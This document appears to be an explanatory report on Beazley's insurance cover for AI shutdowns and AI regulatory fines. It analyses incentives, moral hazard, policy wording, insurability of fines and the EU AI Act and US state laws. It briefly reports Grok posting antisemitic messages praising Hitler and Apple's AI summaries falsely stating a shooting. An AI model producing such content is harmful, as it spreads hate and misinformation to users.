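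### Two companies that switched off their own AI

Companies sometimes publicly switch off their own AI. In January 2025, Apple suspended AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps on its phones. The BBC had complained in December about a summary, shown under its name, which falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of an American health insurer, had shot himself.

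In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI temporarily stopped its chatbot Grok from writing replies on the social network X after the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company blamed a software update that had been active for about sixteen hours.

Neither company said how much its shutdown cost. Both cases would not fit easily under the trigger as Insurance Journal describes it, because the reputational harm had already happened. The evidence of a malfunction is stronger in the Grok case, because xAI traced the behaviour to a particular update. Apple's feature sometimes made mistakes when condensing text, as such systems do, and no single update was at fault.

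The lack of lost income would be an even bigger obstacle, because a business interruption clause does not cover embarrassment. Apple didn't charge for summaries, and few people would have put off buying a phone because it no longer summarized the news. The shutdown cover suits systems that directly bring in money, such as those that approve loans or take bookings. The public rarely hears when a company turns one of those off for a few days.

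### Cases that test the definition

A slow decline in accuracy is a difficult case because no single event marks it. Suppose the lender's AI was trained when interest rates were low and gets slightly worse each month as they rise. The software still works as designed, but after a year the lender decides the results are unacceptable and switches it off.

An agreed threshold would help here by fixing the date of the malfunction. Without one, the claim could fail because of when the problem was first noticed, since the Canadian policy treats a continuing series of events as discovered when the client discovers the first of them. If an engineer noted the decline in June and the lender added the AI endorsement in July, Beazley could argue that the loss began before the cover did. Beazley would also have a good argument against paying if the lender had scheduled the shutdown weeks ahead, since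 replacing an ageing system is an ordinary cost of business.

An audit might instead find that the lender's AI is biased, refusing loans to women more often than to men with the same finances, even though its overall accuracy hasn't fallen since it was installed. The lender would surely be right to switch it off. But whether the AI has malfunctioned depends on whether it was supposed to treat applicants fairly, so a lender would do well to put that in writing beforehand.

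The Canadian policy's discrimination exclusion is another obstacle. It applies to any loss, so it could remove cover for lost income as well as lawsuits. If Beazley attached its AI endorsement to a policy like this without changing the exclusion, the lender might satisfy the shutdown trigger and still receive nothing. A buyer that uses AI to make decisions about people should ask about this exclusion before almost anything else.

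If the vendor withdraws the model, the lender loses its AI without having suspended anything, and the model may have been working well. Cover for suppliers' outages probably wouldn't apply either, because the Canadian wording requires the supplier's interruption to be unintentional and unplanned, and a withdrawal is usually intentional and planned. If the vendor cut the lender off for not paying its bills, Beazley's revised American policy would expressly exclude the loss.

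The lender's claim could depend on whether it acts a few hours before the vendor does. Suppose the vendor warns on Thursday that the model has a serious fault and says it will withdraw the model on Friday. If the lender switches the model off on Thursday, it has suspended a malfunctioning AI and has a reasonable claim, provided that a rented model counts as its own. If it waits until Friday, the vendor has made the decision for it. Neither outcome reflects how careful the lender was, and all the vendor's other customers would have the same problem at the same time.

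In another case, the lender quickly stops the AI after the analyst's chart shows a surge in risky approvals. Two days later, its engineers find that the chart had counted the same applications several times. The AI had been working properly, so if the policy requires a malfunction, it doesn't cover the lender's $120,000 loss.

Beazley's Canadian policy offers help with an "actual or reasonably suspected" data breach, so the client doesn't lose that help if the alarm proves false. The 2024 shutdown endorsement has no such wording and appears to require a real intrusion or real malicious code. The AI endorsement should follow the data breach clause, because a company that must be right about the fault to rely on the cover has a reason to delay switching off its AI. Beazley could still fairly ask for evidence of what the company knew at the time.

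A pause in training is the simplest of these cases to decide and the least favourable to the client. Suppose an AI developer rents computing power for $400,000 a day to train a new model. The model starts behaving strangely, and the developer pauses the run for two weeks to investigate. The developer still owes $5.6 million for the idle machines, but its existing products sell as before.

Under Beazley's guidance, a client that keeps all its revenue has no income loss. The $5.6 million wouldn't count as extra expense either, because the developer did not spend it to protect its income, and the guide excludes prepaid services. The pause may delay the new model's release, but the guide doesn't count delayed sales. If a rival launched first and took the customers for good, Beazley could invoke the exclusion for loss of market. The pause may not even trigger the cover, since Insurance Journal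 describes the endorsements as cover for businesses that deploy AI in their own operations, and this model isn't in use yet. To insure the pause, the developer would need a policy that pays directly for idle computing time.

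## Whether the cover makes firms safer

If Beazley's shutdown cover leads companies to stop faulty AI sooner, it could protect people who have never bought insurance from Beazley, such as a lender's borrowers. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. Stopping a faulty system costs the company money at once.
2. The harm that stopping prevents is uncertain, and some of it may fall on other people.
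3. Companies therefore stop too late.
4. Paying for the stop corrects this.

The lender with the faulty loan-approval AI shows how this would work, though all the figures here are illustrative. Its six-day shutdown costs $360,000, of which the insurance pays $250,000 and the lender bears $110,000. If leaving the AI running has a 20% chance of costing the lender $1 million and otherwise costs it nothing, the expected cost is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000.

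| | Cost to the lender of stopping | Expected cost to the lender of running on | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | $360,000 | $200,000 | Keep running |
| With insurance | $110,000 | $200,000 | Stop |

The insurance changes the lender's decision, but not necessarily for the better. The shutdown still costs $360,000 in total, although Beazley now pays part of it. Stopping saves the lender an expected $200,000, so it is worth the full cost only if it also prevents more than $160,000 of expected harm to other people. With a 20% chance of things going wrong, the harm when they do would have to exceed $800,000, or about $4,000 each for 200 borrowers who should never have received their loans.

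The true threshold may be lower, because some of the lender's lost profit goes to its rivals. If other lenders earned $100,000 from the customers this lender turned away, the shutdown would cost the economy $260,000, and the threshold for expected harm to others would fall to $60,000.

### How well the premises hold

The cover changes the lender's decision about stopping its AI only when the cost of the shutdown falls within a certain range. At $60,000 a day, the lender would stop without insurance if it expected to be back within about three days, since the shutdown would cost less than $200,000. If it expected to be down for more than seven and a half days, it would keep the AI running even with insurance, because the sublimit would run out and its own share would exceed $200,000. So the cover does little to change the decision of a company that can go back to last month's model in an afternoon,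 or of one that needs a month to retrain.

A lender whose AI approves too many risky applicants loses money on the loans, so it already has a good reason to stop using the AI. If the AI wrongly refuses women, the applicants bear most of the harm, and many never find out why they were refused. The case for paying the lender to stop is much stronger there, but a discrimination exclusion like the one in the 2024 Canadian policy could remove the cover.

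AI suppliers often bear very little of the harm. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, they typically cap what they owe a business customer at twelve months of fees. Much of the remaining risk falls on smaller companies and on consumers, who have no contract with the developer.

Showing that companies stop too late is harder. An uninsured lender is wrong to keep its AI running only if the harm to others is large enough. Without that harm, the lender is right to keep it running, and insurance would lead it into a shutdown that costs $160,000 more than it saves.

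Firms also delay shutdowns for reasons that insurance doesn't address. The head of lending may be unsure that there is a fault, or unwilling to admit to one, and Beazley pays the company rather than the person who has to decide. Apple's news summaries were free, so lost income can hardly explain why Apple took until January to suspend them after the BBC complained in December.

Finally, the cover encourages the lender to stop the AI only if the lender expects to be paid, and it has to decide before it knows whether Beazley will accept the claim. If the chance of payment is *p*, stopping costs the lender $360,000 − *p* × $250,000 on average, which is less than $200,000 only when *p* is above 64%. A vague definition of a malfunction could easily leave the lender less confident than that. The lender may also fear a higher premium. If it expects a claim to add $40,000 a year for three years,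 stopping costs it $230,000 even when payment is certain, so it keeps the AI running.

Other insurance could also undo the effect. Suppose Beazley's regulatory cover would pay $500,000 of the lender's possible $1 million loss. Keeping the system running would then have an expected cost of $100,000, slightly less than the $110,000 cost of stopping. Beazley could refuse to pay if the lender knew about the fault and carried on, because the cover is for unintentional misuse. A lender that only suspected a fault would have a stronger claim, which would give it a reason not to investigate closely.

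### Why an insured lender might test less

Insurance can also make companies less careful about preventing losses, because someone else will bear them. Economists call this moral hazard.

Suppose the lender could spend $15,000 a year on extra testing to cut the chance of a fault by ten percentage points. Without insurance, the lender leaves a faulty AI running at an expected cost of $200,000, so testing saves it $20,000 on average and is worth doing. With insurance, it stops a faulty AI and bears a cost of $110,000. Testing then saves only $11,000 on average, so the lender skips it.

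The cover therefore makes the lender quicker to stop a faulty AI but also more likely to have one. Suppose the chance of a fault is 30% a year without the tests and 20% with them. The uninsured lender runs the tests and keeps using any faulty AI, which costs it an average of $55,000 a year, including the tests. The insured lender skips the tests and stops any faulty AI, at an average cost of $108,000 a year, which it shares with Beazley. The extra $53,000 a year protects other people from the faults that an uninsured lender would have left running, about one every five years. That is worth paying only if each of those faults would do more than $265,000 of expected harm to others, compared with $160,000 if there were no moral hazard.

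The threshold returns to $160,000 if Beazley can persuade the insured lender to test. Beazley has good reason to try, because each year of testing would save it $25,000 in claims on average, in addition to saving the lender $11,000. If Beazley cut the premium by $10,000 for clients that test, the lender would gain $21,000 by spending $15,000 on testing, and Beazley would still be $15,000 better off.

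In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated steps that make a loss smaller from steps that make it less likely. Insurance tends to replace steps that make a loss smaller, since the insurer would pay for much of the damage anyway. But it can encourage steps that make a loss less likely if the premium falls when the client takes them. Beazley's cover is unusual in these terms because it pays for switching off the AI, which makes the loss smaller. It gives the client no similar help with testing unless Beazley charges less to clients that test.

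### Retentions, sublimits and conditions

A simpler remedy is to make the client bear more of the loss. If Beazley lowered the sublimit from $250,000 to $200,000, or raised the retention from $50,000 to $130,000, the lender would bear $160,000 of its six-day shutdown. Testing would then save it $16,000 on average, slightly more than the tests cost, and stopping would still be cheaper than continuing. The lender's share has to be between $150,000 and $200,000, because the lender wouldn't test if its share were smaller and wouldn't stop if it were larger.

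A real insurer couldn't set a retention or sublimit that precisely, and sometimes none would work. If the tests cost $25,000, the lender wouldn't run them under any retention or sublimit, because they would save even an uninsured lender only $20,000. The tests would still be worth running because they would save the lender and Beazley a combined $36,000, so Beazley would have to reward or require them.

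An insurer can leave part of the loss with the client, or it can observe how careful the client is and set its terms accordingly. Steven Shavell analysed this choice in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979). If the insurer can observe care cheaply and accurately, it can safely offer fuller cover. Otherwise, the client should usually bear a share of the loss.

To observe how carefully a client uses AI, Beazley would have to ask questions before the sale and attach conditions afterwards. It might, for instance, require the lender to test each new version of its model and log every decision. The law firm DAC Beachcroft considers some independent monitoring and recording of an AI's decisions essential, especially where safety is at stake. Its example is an AI in a food factory that "corrects" a problem by changing the ratio of ingredients, which could make the product dangerous if nobody notices.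 A log would also help the client, which needs evidence of a malfunction to claim for a shutdown.

Some AI insurers already go further. CSIS reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures only AI agents that meet its own safety standard, and that outside evaluators check compliance every quarter.

But if the conditions were so strict that one missed test could void the cover, the lender would be less sure of payment. If it put the chance of payment below 64%, it would go back to running the faulty AI. A better condition would reduce the payment only when the missed test was related to the fault.

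### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that sets conditions for thousands of clients acts much like a regulator. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers can control risky behaviour through prices, policy terms and safety advice. It says they sometimes do this better than the government because they have their own money at stake and information about losses.

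There is some historical support for the idea that insurers can improve safety. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that American states and cities still adopt its model codes. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that insurance mainly spreads losses and that insurers often have little ability or incentive to reduce them. One reason is that if Beazley pays to make the lender's AI safer, the lender can switch to a cheaper insurer at the next renewal and keep the improvement.

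An insurer that pays for AI shutdowns gains when there are fewer of them, but that could mean either that systems have fewer faults or that clients leave faulty systems running. Fire insurance doesn't have this problem, because a fire insurer gains whenever a building becomes safer. Better testing would serve both Beazley and the public. But if Beazley defined a malfunction narrowly, or was slow to consent to a shutdown, it might save money and harm the public.

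The conflict mostly disappears if the same insurer would also have to pay for the harm that a shutdown prevents. At a 20% chance of harm, Beazley's $250,000 payment saves it money only if it would otherwise face claims of more than $1.25 million. An insurer can easily face claims that large if a company doesn't shut down its network to contain ransomware, which may be why Beazley could include voluntary shutdown in a town council's policy for less than £300 a year. It is much less likely to face them over an AI's unfair decisions if the policy excludes most claims about unfairness.

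### What Beazley asks its clients

Before the shutdown cover launched, CSIS reported that Beazley's underwriters ask clients structured questions about AI governance (the rules and people that control how a company uses AI) as a condition of cover. Neither the questions nor the answers that would lead Beazley to turn a client away are public. It is unclear whether Beazley added questions for the new endorsement. Business Quarter says only that policies remain subject to underwriting requirements and that clients remain responsible for governance.

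Beazley has a team that could write such questions. Craig Linton, its AI and emerging risk strategy lead, helps develop its applications, guidelines and policy language, according to his speaker profile at SecureWorld, a series of security conferences.

Beazley's older forms suggest the level of detail to expect. In one cyber application, Beazley asks whether a named person is in charge of information security and reports to the board or chief executive, and whether the client reviews its security framework every year. In a ransomware form, Beazley (2022) asked how many "service accounts" (accounts used by programs rather than people) had full administrative control of the client's network. The question predates the boom in AI agents but suits them well, since an agent with such an account can do far more damage than one without.

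The most useful questions for Beazley to ask the lender would be about stopping the AI, such as who has the authority to switch it off at night, how long it takes to return to the previous version, and when the lender last tried it. The answers would help to predict the length of a shutdown and the size of the claim. *Questions insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* (Wallens and Gibby, 2025), from the law firm Browne Jacobson, begins with the more basic question of which forms of AI a client uses.

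Other insurers seem to vary widely. Dan Burke, who leads the cyber practice at the broker Woodruff Sawyer, said in CFO Brew's *AI risks bring new scrutiny to cyber insurance policies* (2026) that cyber underwriters had become much more interested in how companies use governance frameworks to reduce AI risk. But Selorm Kofi Domeh, a broking manager at Talbot Jones quoted by Sellers, said insurers had no consistent set of questions about how clients use AI. Brokers mostly have to work out for themselves what an insurer would want to know. Both accounts could be true, since underwriters can care about governance without having a standard set of questions about it.

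A question helps only if the client answers it honestly and correctly. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* advises companies to make sure the people who buy insurance for them know how the business uses AI, and to clarify whether they must update the insurer during the year. Updates matter more for AI than for most risks, because the lender could answer every question truthfully in January and be running a different model by March. Munich Re's *The new frontier of underwriting AI risk* notes that some clients may also be reluctant to explain how their AI works because they regard the details as confidential.

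### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have asked about security for years, so their record is the best available guide to whether such questions reduce losses. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reviews the evidence. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives, and several Beazley employees contributed to it.

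There is fairly good evidence that companies spend more on security to get insurance. In a survey by Sophos, 76% of companies said they had done so. In another, by Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell security products, so they have an interest in these results. More importantly, the surveys measured spending, not losses. A company might buy a product to satisfy its insurer and never set it up properly.

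Pain and Romanosky also cite a study which found that companies that regularly test their plans for responding to an attack are significantly less likely to make a breach-related claim. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns actual claims, but it doesn't show that the tests prevented them, since well-run companies probably test their plans and also do many other things that keep attackers out. A better study would compare similar companies whose insurer introduced the same requirement at different times. The review's evidence is mainly surveys, case studies and correlations.

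The clearest individual cases of insurers helping to make firms safer involve specific warnings. In March 2024, insurers told their clients about a flaw in Citrix software and how to fix it, which gave the clients a chance to act before ransomware gangs attacked them. Similarly, if three clients reported the same fault in an AI model, their insurer could warn all its other clients that use the model.

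The evidence on prices is less encouraging. Pain and Romanosky describe a 2025 study by Ning that used data from one of the largest American insurance brokers. It found that insurers chose clients largely by their answers to questionnaires, although automated security scores from outside firms may predict claims better. Insurers also managed their risk mainly by capping cover and did little to fine-tune prices. Capping is the cruder of the lender's two remedies, because it makes the client bear more of a large loss but does not reward testing.

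The available discounts may be too small to persuade firms to invest in security. Pain and Romanosky doubt that a company would spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit. The lender's tests are more promising because they cost only $15,000.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff were more critical in a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, concluding that cyber insurance had largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and on how much they covered, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. They also arguably helped finance criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

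CSIS accepts most of this but concludes that insurers failed because they couldn't check what clients told them. This explanation does fit Ning's finding about questionnaires. CSIS recommends that licensed organisations independently verify companies' AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the paper, so the recommendation deserves some caution. Verification also wouldn't stop insurers from competing for clients by requiring less of it.

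Pain and Romanosky report that many clients make little use of the preventive services that come with their policies, partly because they worry that what they reveal will affect their future premiums or cover. If testing revealed a fault before it did any harm, telling Beazley might protect other lenders with the same model, but it could also raise the lender's own premium. Beazley could encourage such reports by promising not to use them against the client at renewal.

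## Covering AI investigations and fines

A regulator may learn of a fault in the lender's AI before the lender has told Beazley anything, perhaps because refused applicants complained. In that situation, Beazley's AI Regulatory Defence & Penalties endorsement covers the lender's costs of responding to the regulator and may also cover the fine.

Insurance Journal says the cover for investigations and fines applies to a client's "own unintentional misuse of AI". Business Quarter says an allegation that a company's use of AI broke the rules is enough. The difference matters most to a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, since it has legal bills but no misuse on which to base a claim.

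Legal costs are usually easier to insure than fines. An innocent company can run up the same legal bill as a guilty one, so paying the bill doesn't reward wrongdoing, and the insurer can control the cost by approving the lawyers. A fine is a punishment, and many legal systems discourage letting someone else pay it. The handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms to claim on insurance for an FCA fine but allows them to insure the cost of defending themselves.

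Some investigations end without a fine. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years but paid no fine, so cover like Beazley's could have paid only for its lawyers.

Beazley probably pays a fine only if the policy covers that kind of proceeding, the misuse was unintentional, the law allows insurance for the fine, and enough of the policy's coverage limit remains.

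### From the first letter to the settlement

Beazley probably built the endorsement on its existing regulatory clause. A recent version of that clause appears in Beazley's *Renewal Schedule* (2026), the policy it sold to the British Kendo Association in March. Like the clause in the 2024 Canadian policy, it covers only proceedings over data or security breaches. Other insurers set similar limits. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy*, for example, lists its cover for regulatory fines under "Privacy". The AI endorsement has to widen the trigger for Beazley's cover, but it may leave the surrounding definitions unchanged.

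Under those definitions, cover begins fairly early. A regulatory proceeding includes "a request for information", so Beazley could start paying for lawyers when the first formal letter arrives. It is less clear whether Beazley would pay if a regulator sent the same questionnaire to every lender in the country, because the policy also requires a proceeding "against" the client. The definition mentions only civil proceedings, so criminal prosecutions fall outside it.

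The policy covers lawyers, civil fines and money that a regulator makes the client set aside for consumers. It doesn't cover staff time, audits or the cost of complying with the regulator's orders. Suppose the lender spends $120,000 on lawyers and $80,000 on its employees' time, pays a $150,000 fine, and then spends $400,000 on rebuilding and auditing its model. Beazley would count only the legal fees and the fine, which come to $270,000, or 36% of the $750,000 total, before subtracting the retention. The figures here and in the examples below are illustrative.

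If a client refuses a settlement that Beazley recommends and the regulator would accept, Beazley pays only 60% of the later legal costs and of any amount above the settlement. If the lender turned down a $150,000 settlement, spent another $100,000 on lawyers and was then fined $300,000, it would pay $100,000 of the extra $250,000.

The client also agrees not to admit liability without Beazley's written consent. This term is common, but it fits badly with AI regulation. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, a regulator setting a fine considers how far the company cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself, so admitting a breach early can reduce the fine. Beazley's policy makes an exception for notices that data breach laws require but not for reports about AI, and a buyer would do well to ask for one.

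### What counts as unintentional

"Unintentional misuse" could mean that the company didn't intend to use the AI in a certain way, or that it didn't intend to break the law. The first reading would make the cover almost useless, because companies nearly always use their AI on purpose. The March policy suggests the second, since it excludes an "intentional or knowing violation of the law".

The word also has to cover carelessness. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The AI Act also requires regulators to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, but only as one of several factors. If the GDPR rule also applies to the AI Act, every fine under the Act will involve at least negligence, and a policy that covered only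 blameless mistakes would never pay one.

Ignorance of the law is the easiest case to defend. Suppose a European retailer buys call-centre software that rates its employees' moods from their voices. Nobody there knows that since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The retailer meant to use the software but didn't mean to break the law, so it should pass the test.

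The claim could also fail because the March policy excludes acts from before the policy began if a senior person "could have reasonably foreseen" that they would lead to a claim. That is a much lower bar than knowledge. A retailer that had used the software for a year before buying cover might not be covered for that year's acts, even if no senior person knew they would lead to a claim.

Cover is harder to judge if the retailer ignored a warning, and could depend on who received it. Under the March policy, the company is treated as knowing only what its "control group" knows, which includes its directors, officers, risk manager and most senior lawyer. If the retailer's general counsel read a memo explaining the ban and did nothing, Beazley would have a strong argument that the violation was knowing. If the memo got no further than a call-centre manager, the retailer would probably keep its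 cover.

This rule is fair to large companies, whose boards can't read every email, but it gives them a reason to keep bad news from senior people. A warning can also be wrong. If one lawyer said the software was illegal and another said it fell within the safety exception, a retailer that followed the second took a risk without knowing it was breaking the law. A sensible endorsement would protect a company that reasonably relied on legal advice, even if the advice proved mistaken.

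The cover should work best when staff break company rules. Suppose a recruiter at the retailer uses a forbidden chatbot to rank job applicants. Because the recruiter isn't in the control group, the insurance policy doesn't attribute the recruiter's knowledge to the retailer, though the recruiter might personally lose cover. If a director knew that half the department used the chatbot and said nothing, the written rule would help the retailer much less.

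Even so, the retailer might not be paid. The March policy excludes discrimination and employment practices, the latter including "any actual or alleged refusal to employ any person". Unless the AI endorsement overrides these exclusions, an investigation into AI hiring would fall under employment practices liability insurance, which covers claims by workers and applicants.

Beazley would cover legal costs more generously than the fine in all these cases. If a client is accused of deliberately breaking the law, the March policy pays for its defense until a final ruling that can't be appealed establishes that the client did so. Many regulatory cases settle before such a ruling.

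### Whether the law lets an insurer pay a fine

Even if the policy covers a fine, the law may not allow the insurer to pay it. In their 2018 guide *The price of data security*, the law firm DLA Piper and the broker Aon found that GDPR fines were generally insurable in only two of the thirty European countries they examined: Finland and Norway. AI Act fines are so similar in form that courts may well treat them the same way.

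Italy has one of the clearest rules. Article 12 of its Private Insurance Code prohibits insurance against administrative penalties and kidnap ransoms. In France, which has relied more on general principles, a committee of financial lawyers in Paris, the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière, concluded in 2022 that administrative fines were uninsurable.

Apart from the FCA's ban, whether a fine can be insured under English law depends largely on fault. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed, because the liability was Safeway's own. But in *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), a motorist fined for driving without insurance recovered the money from the brokers who had misled him about his cover. Neither case was about an insurer paying a fine, but they suggest that a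 fine for an innocent breach might be insurable in England and that cover for a negligent breach is doubtful.

American states differ widely on whether penalties can be insured, and much of the law concerns punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. New York and Colorado don't allow insurance for punitive damages, so their courts could easily object to insuring fines too. Delaware is much more permissive. Its Supreme Court held in *RSUI v Murdock* (2021) that public policy did not bar insurance even for a director's fraud.

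The name of a payment doesn't always decide whether insurance covers it. The investment bank Bear Stearns paid $140 million to settle with a regulator, and in 2021 New York's highest court held that this was not a penalty under the bank's insurance policies because the sum reflected its clients' profits. A lender that pays money into a fund for refused applicants could make a similar argument.

California is an exception to the rule that legal costs are easier to insure than fines. Section 533.5 of its Insurance Code bars both insurance for fines and any duty to defend the client when the state attorney general or a local prosecutor sues under the unfair competition or false advertising laws. If Californian prosecutors used these laws against a company over its AI, Beazley might be unable to cover either the fines or the legal costs.

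The main objection behind these restrictions is that a fine can't deter a company that doesn't pay it. Defenders of cover usually reply that damages also deter carelessness, yet hardly anyone wants to ban insurance against them. The insured company also still pays the retention and a higher premium at renewal, and faces bad publicity. Some defenders add that a fine can't deter a breach the company didn't know about, but this argument is weak because fines for negligence are partly meant to make companies look for breaches.

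The objection matters more for small fines than for large ones. The British Kendo Association's retention is £1,000, so a client with the same terms and a covered £20,000 fine would pay a twentieth of it, which leaves little deterrent. With a fine of tens of millions, the policy would pay such a small share that the deterrent would hardly change.

Regulators can also directly prevent insurance from covering a fine. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settles a case, it routinely makes the defendant promise not to claim the penalty from an insurer.

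Insurers try to avoid some of these problems by choosing which law applies. Under the March policy, the insurability of penalties depends on the law of "the applicable venue that most favors coverage". A company incorporated in Delaware and fined in Colorado could therefore argue for Delaware law. The clause mainly stops Beazley from using a stricter law to refuse a claim. It can't make a payment legal where a mandatory rule forbids it, so an Italian company fined in Italy would gain little. It wouldn't help the British Kendo Association with an American fine either, because the policy excludes every claim under US or Canadian law.

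### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine, each given as a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower one. The 2026 amendments extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps" (companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized), except for fines over banned practices.

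| Breach | Maximum under the Act | Small company, €20 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | Large company, €1 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a banned way | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 million | €35 million | €70 million |
| Breaking most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €600,000 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Misleading a regulator | €7.5 million or 1% | €200,000 | €1 million | €10 million |

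The small mid-cap faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaking an ordinary duty, but up to €35 million, more than a third of its turnover, for using a banned tool. A negligent first offence would normally deserve much less than these maximums.

Suppose the retailer with the mood-rating software has a turnover of €1 billion and a €500,000 sublimit for AI investigations. Its lawyers cost €300,000, which leaves €200,000 for the fine, ignoring the retention. If the regulator imposed the maximum €70 million, the insurance would pay 0.7% of the total bill. The April draft caps this cover at 10% of the policy limit, so the retailer would need a €700 million policy limit to cover the whole fine.

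The same sublimit covers a larger share of the cost when the fine is smaller. With a €250,000 fine, the insurance would pay €500,000 of the €550,000 total for the fine and lawyers, or 91%. In Italy, where it couldn't pay any of the fine, it would still pay the €300,000 for lawyers. A buyer should probably think of this cover as legal expenses insurance that may also pay a modest fine.

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the duties in the EU AI Act, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains. For now, this leaves regulators with fewer reasons to fine companies that use AI.

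| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
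| Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as in hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The lender's loan-approval AI is classed as high-risk, so most of the Act's rules for it don't apply yet. A one-year policy bought on the day Beazley launched the endorsement would expire more than two months before those rules take effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the delay doesn't cover the transparency duties, even for high-risk systems. A marketing team that forgets to label an AI-generated video of a real person is therefore more likely to need the cover today than a lender with a biased model. Older laws on data protection and discrimination still apply to both.

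Beazley's cover is a poor match for the newest ban, which the European Union introduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company that merely uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited images, because the regulation excludes accidental generation. A user's breach could therefore never count as "unintentional misuse". An AI supplier can break the same ban by failing to install reasonable safeguards, which may be mere negligence, but the endorsement is for companies' use of AI in their own operations.

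### State laws in America

Colorado passed the best-known American law for companies that use AI to make important decisions about people, then replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new version drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps requirements to disclose information and keep records. The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

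The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, much lower than the European figures. But the attorney general will enforce the Act under Colorado's consumer protection law, which counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. If the lender refused 500 applicants without telling them what the law requires, its maximum penalty would be $10 million.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* says Colorado's attorney general must give companies 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured, unless it is "known or repeated". This leaves little for insurance to pay. A company that makes an honest first mistake can usually fix it and avoid the penalty, while one that knew about the violation can expect a penalty but may lose its cover. Beazley would mainly pay for honest mistakes that were repeated or could not be cured. The lender would probably have to pay for the cure, since Beazley's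 existing definition of penalties excludes compliance costs.

Texas offers even less scope. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so using a biased model doesn't by itself break the law. But in Illinois, the Human Rights Act has since the same month prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended. An employer can easily break that law by accident, but the exclusions for employment and discrimination may then remove the cover.

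California has added limits on automated employment decisions. Snape (2026), in *California’s new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI*, reported in October that the changes were making underwriters pay more attention to human oversight, contracts with AI vendors and possible exclusions. Employment practices liability insurance (EPLI), which should cover a hiring case, may therefore start to exclude it too.

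### QBE's earlier cover

QBE had been selling insurance for AI fines for more than a year when Beazley launched its endorsement. QBE North America (2025) announced cover in July 2025 for "fines, penalties and defense costs for evolving regulations", and mentioned the EU AI Act and new American state laws. AXA XL's endorsement for generative AI also covers violations of the AI Act, according to Life Insurance International.

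QBE North America and Beazley both promise to pay for lawyers and fines, but QBE bases its description of the trigger on the law the client may have broken, while Beazley bases its description on what the client did with its AI. If a regulator accused a lender of violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 by using AI that refuses loans to women, the case would fit Beazley's description, provided the bias was unintentional. QBE could argue that a law more than fifty years old is not an evolving regulation.

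The reverse could happen if the lender forgot to keep a record that a new AI law requires. That would clearly breach an AI regulation, but it is less obviously a misuse of AI. Business Quarter's broader description, "allegations of regulatory non-compliance", would include it.

QBE's announcement doesn't restrict the cover to unintentional breaches. This probably makes little difference, because liability policies usually exclude deliberate lawbreaking. Neither QBE's announcement nor Beazley's gives a limit for regulatory losses or lists the countries whose fines are covered, so the announcements don't show which cover is better.

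### Penalties the cover might have met

Neither insurer seems to have reported a claim under its regulatory cover, though insurers rarely publish individual claims. Some past penalties show how the cover might work.

Beazley's *From hype to liability* discusses the SEC's first cases over false claims about AI, in which two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000, and calls the penalties "warning shots". The new endorsement would probably not have paid in these cases. The advisers were penalised for exaggerating their use of AI, which is hard to describe as misusing it, and the March policy excludes misleading advertising and violations of securities law. Beazley treats these cases as a risk for directors and officers, who have their own type of insurance.

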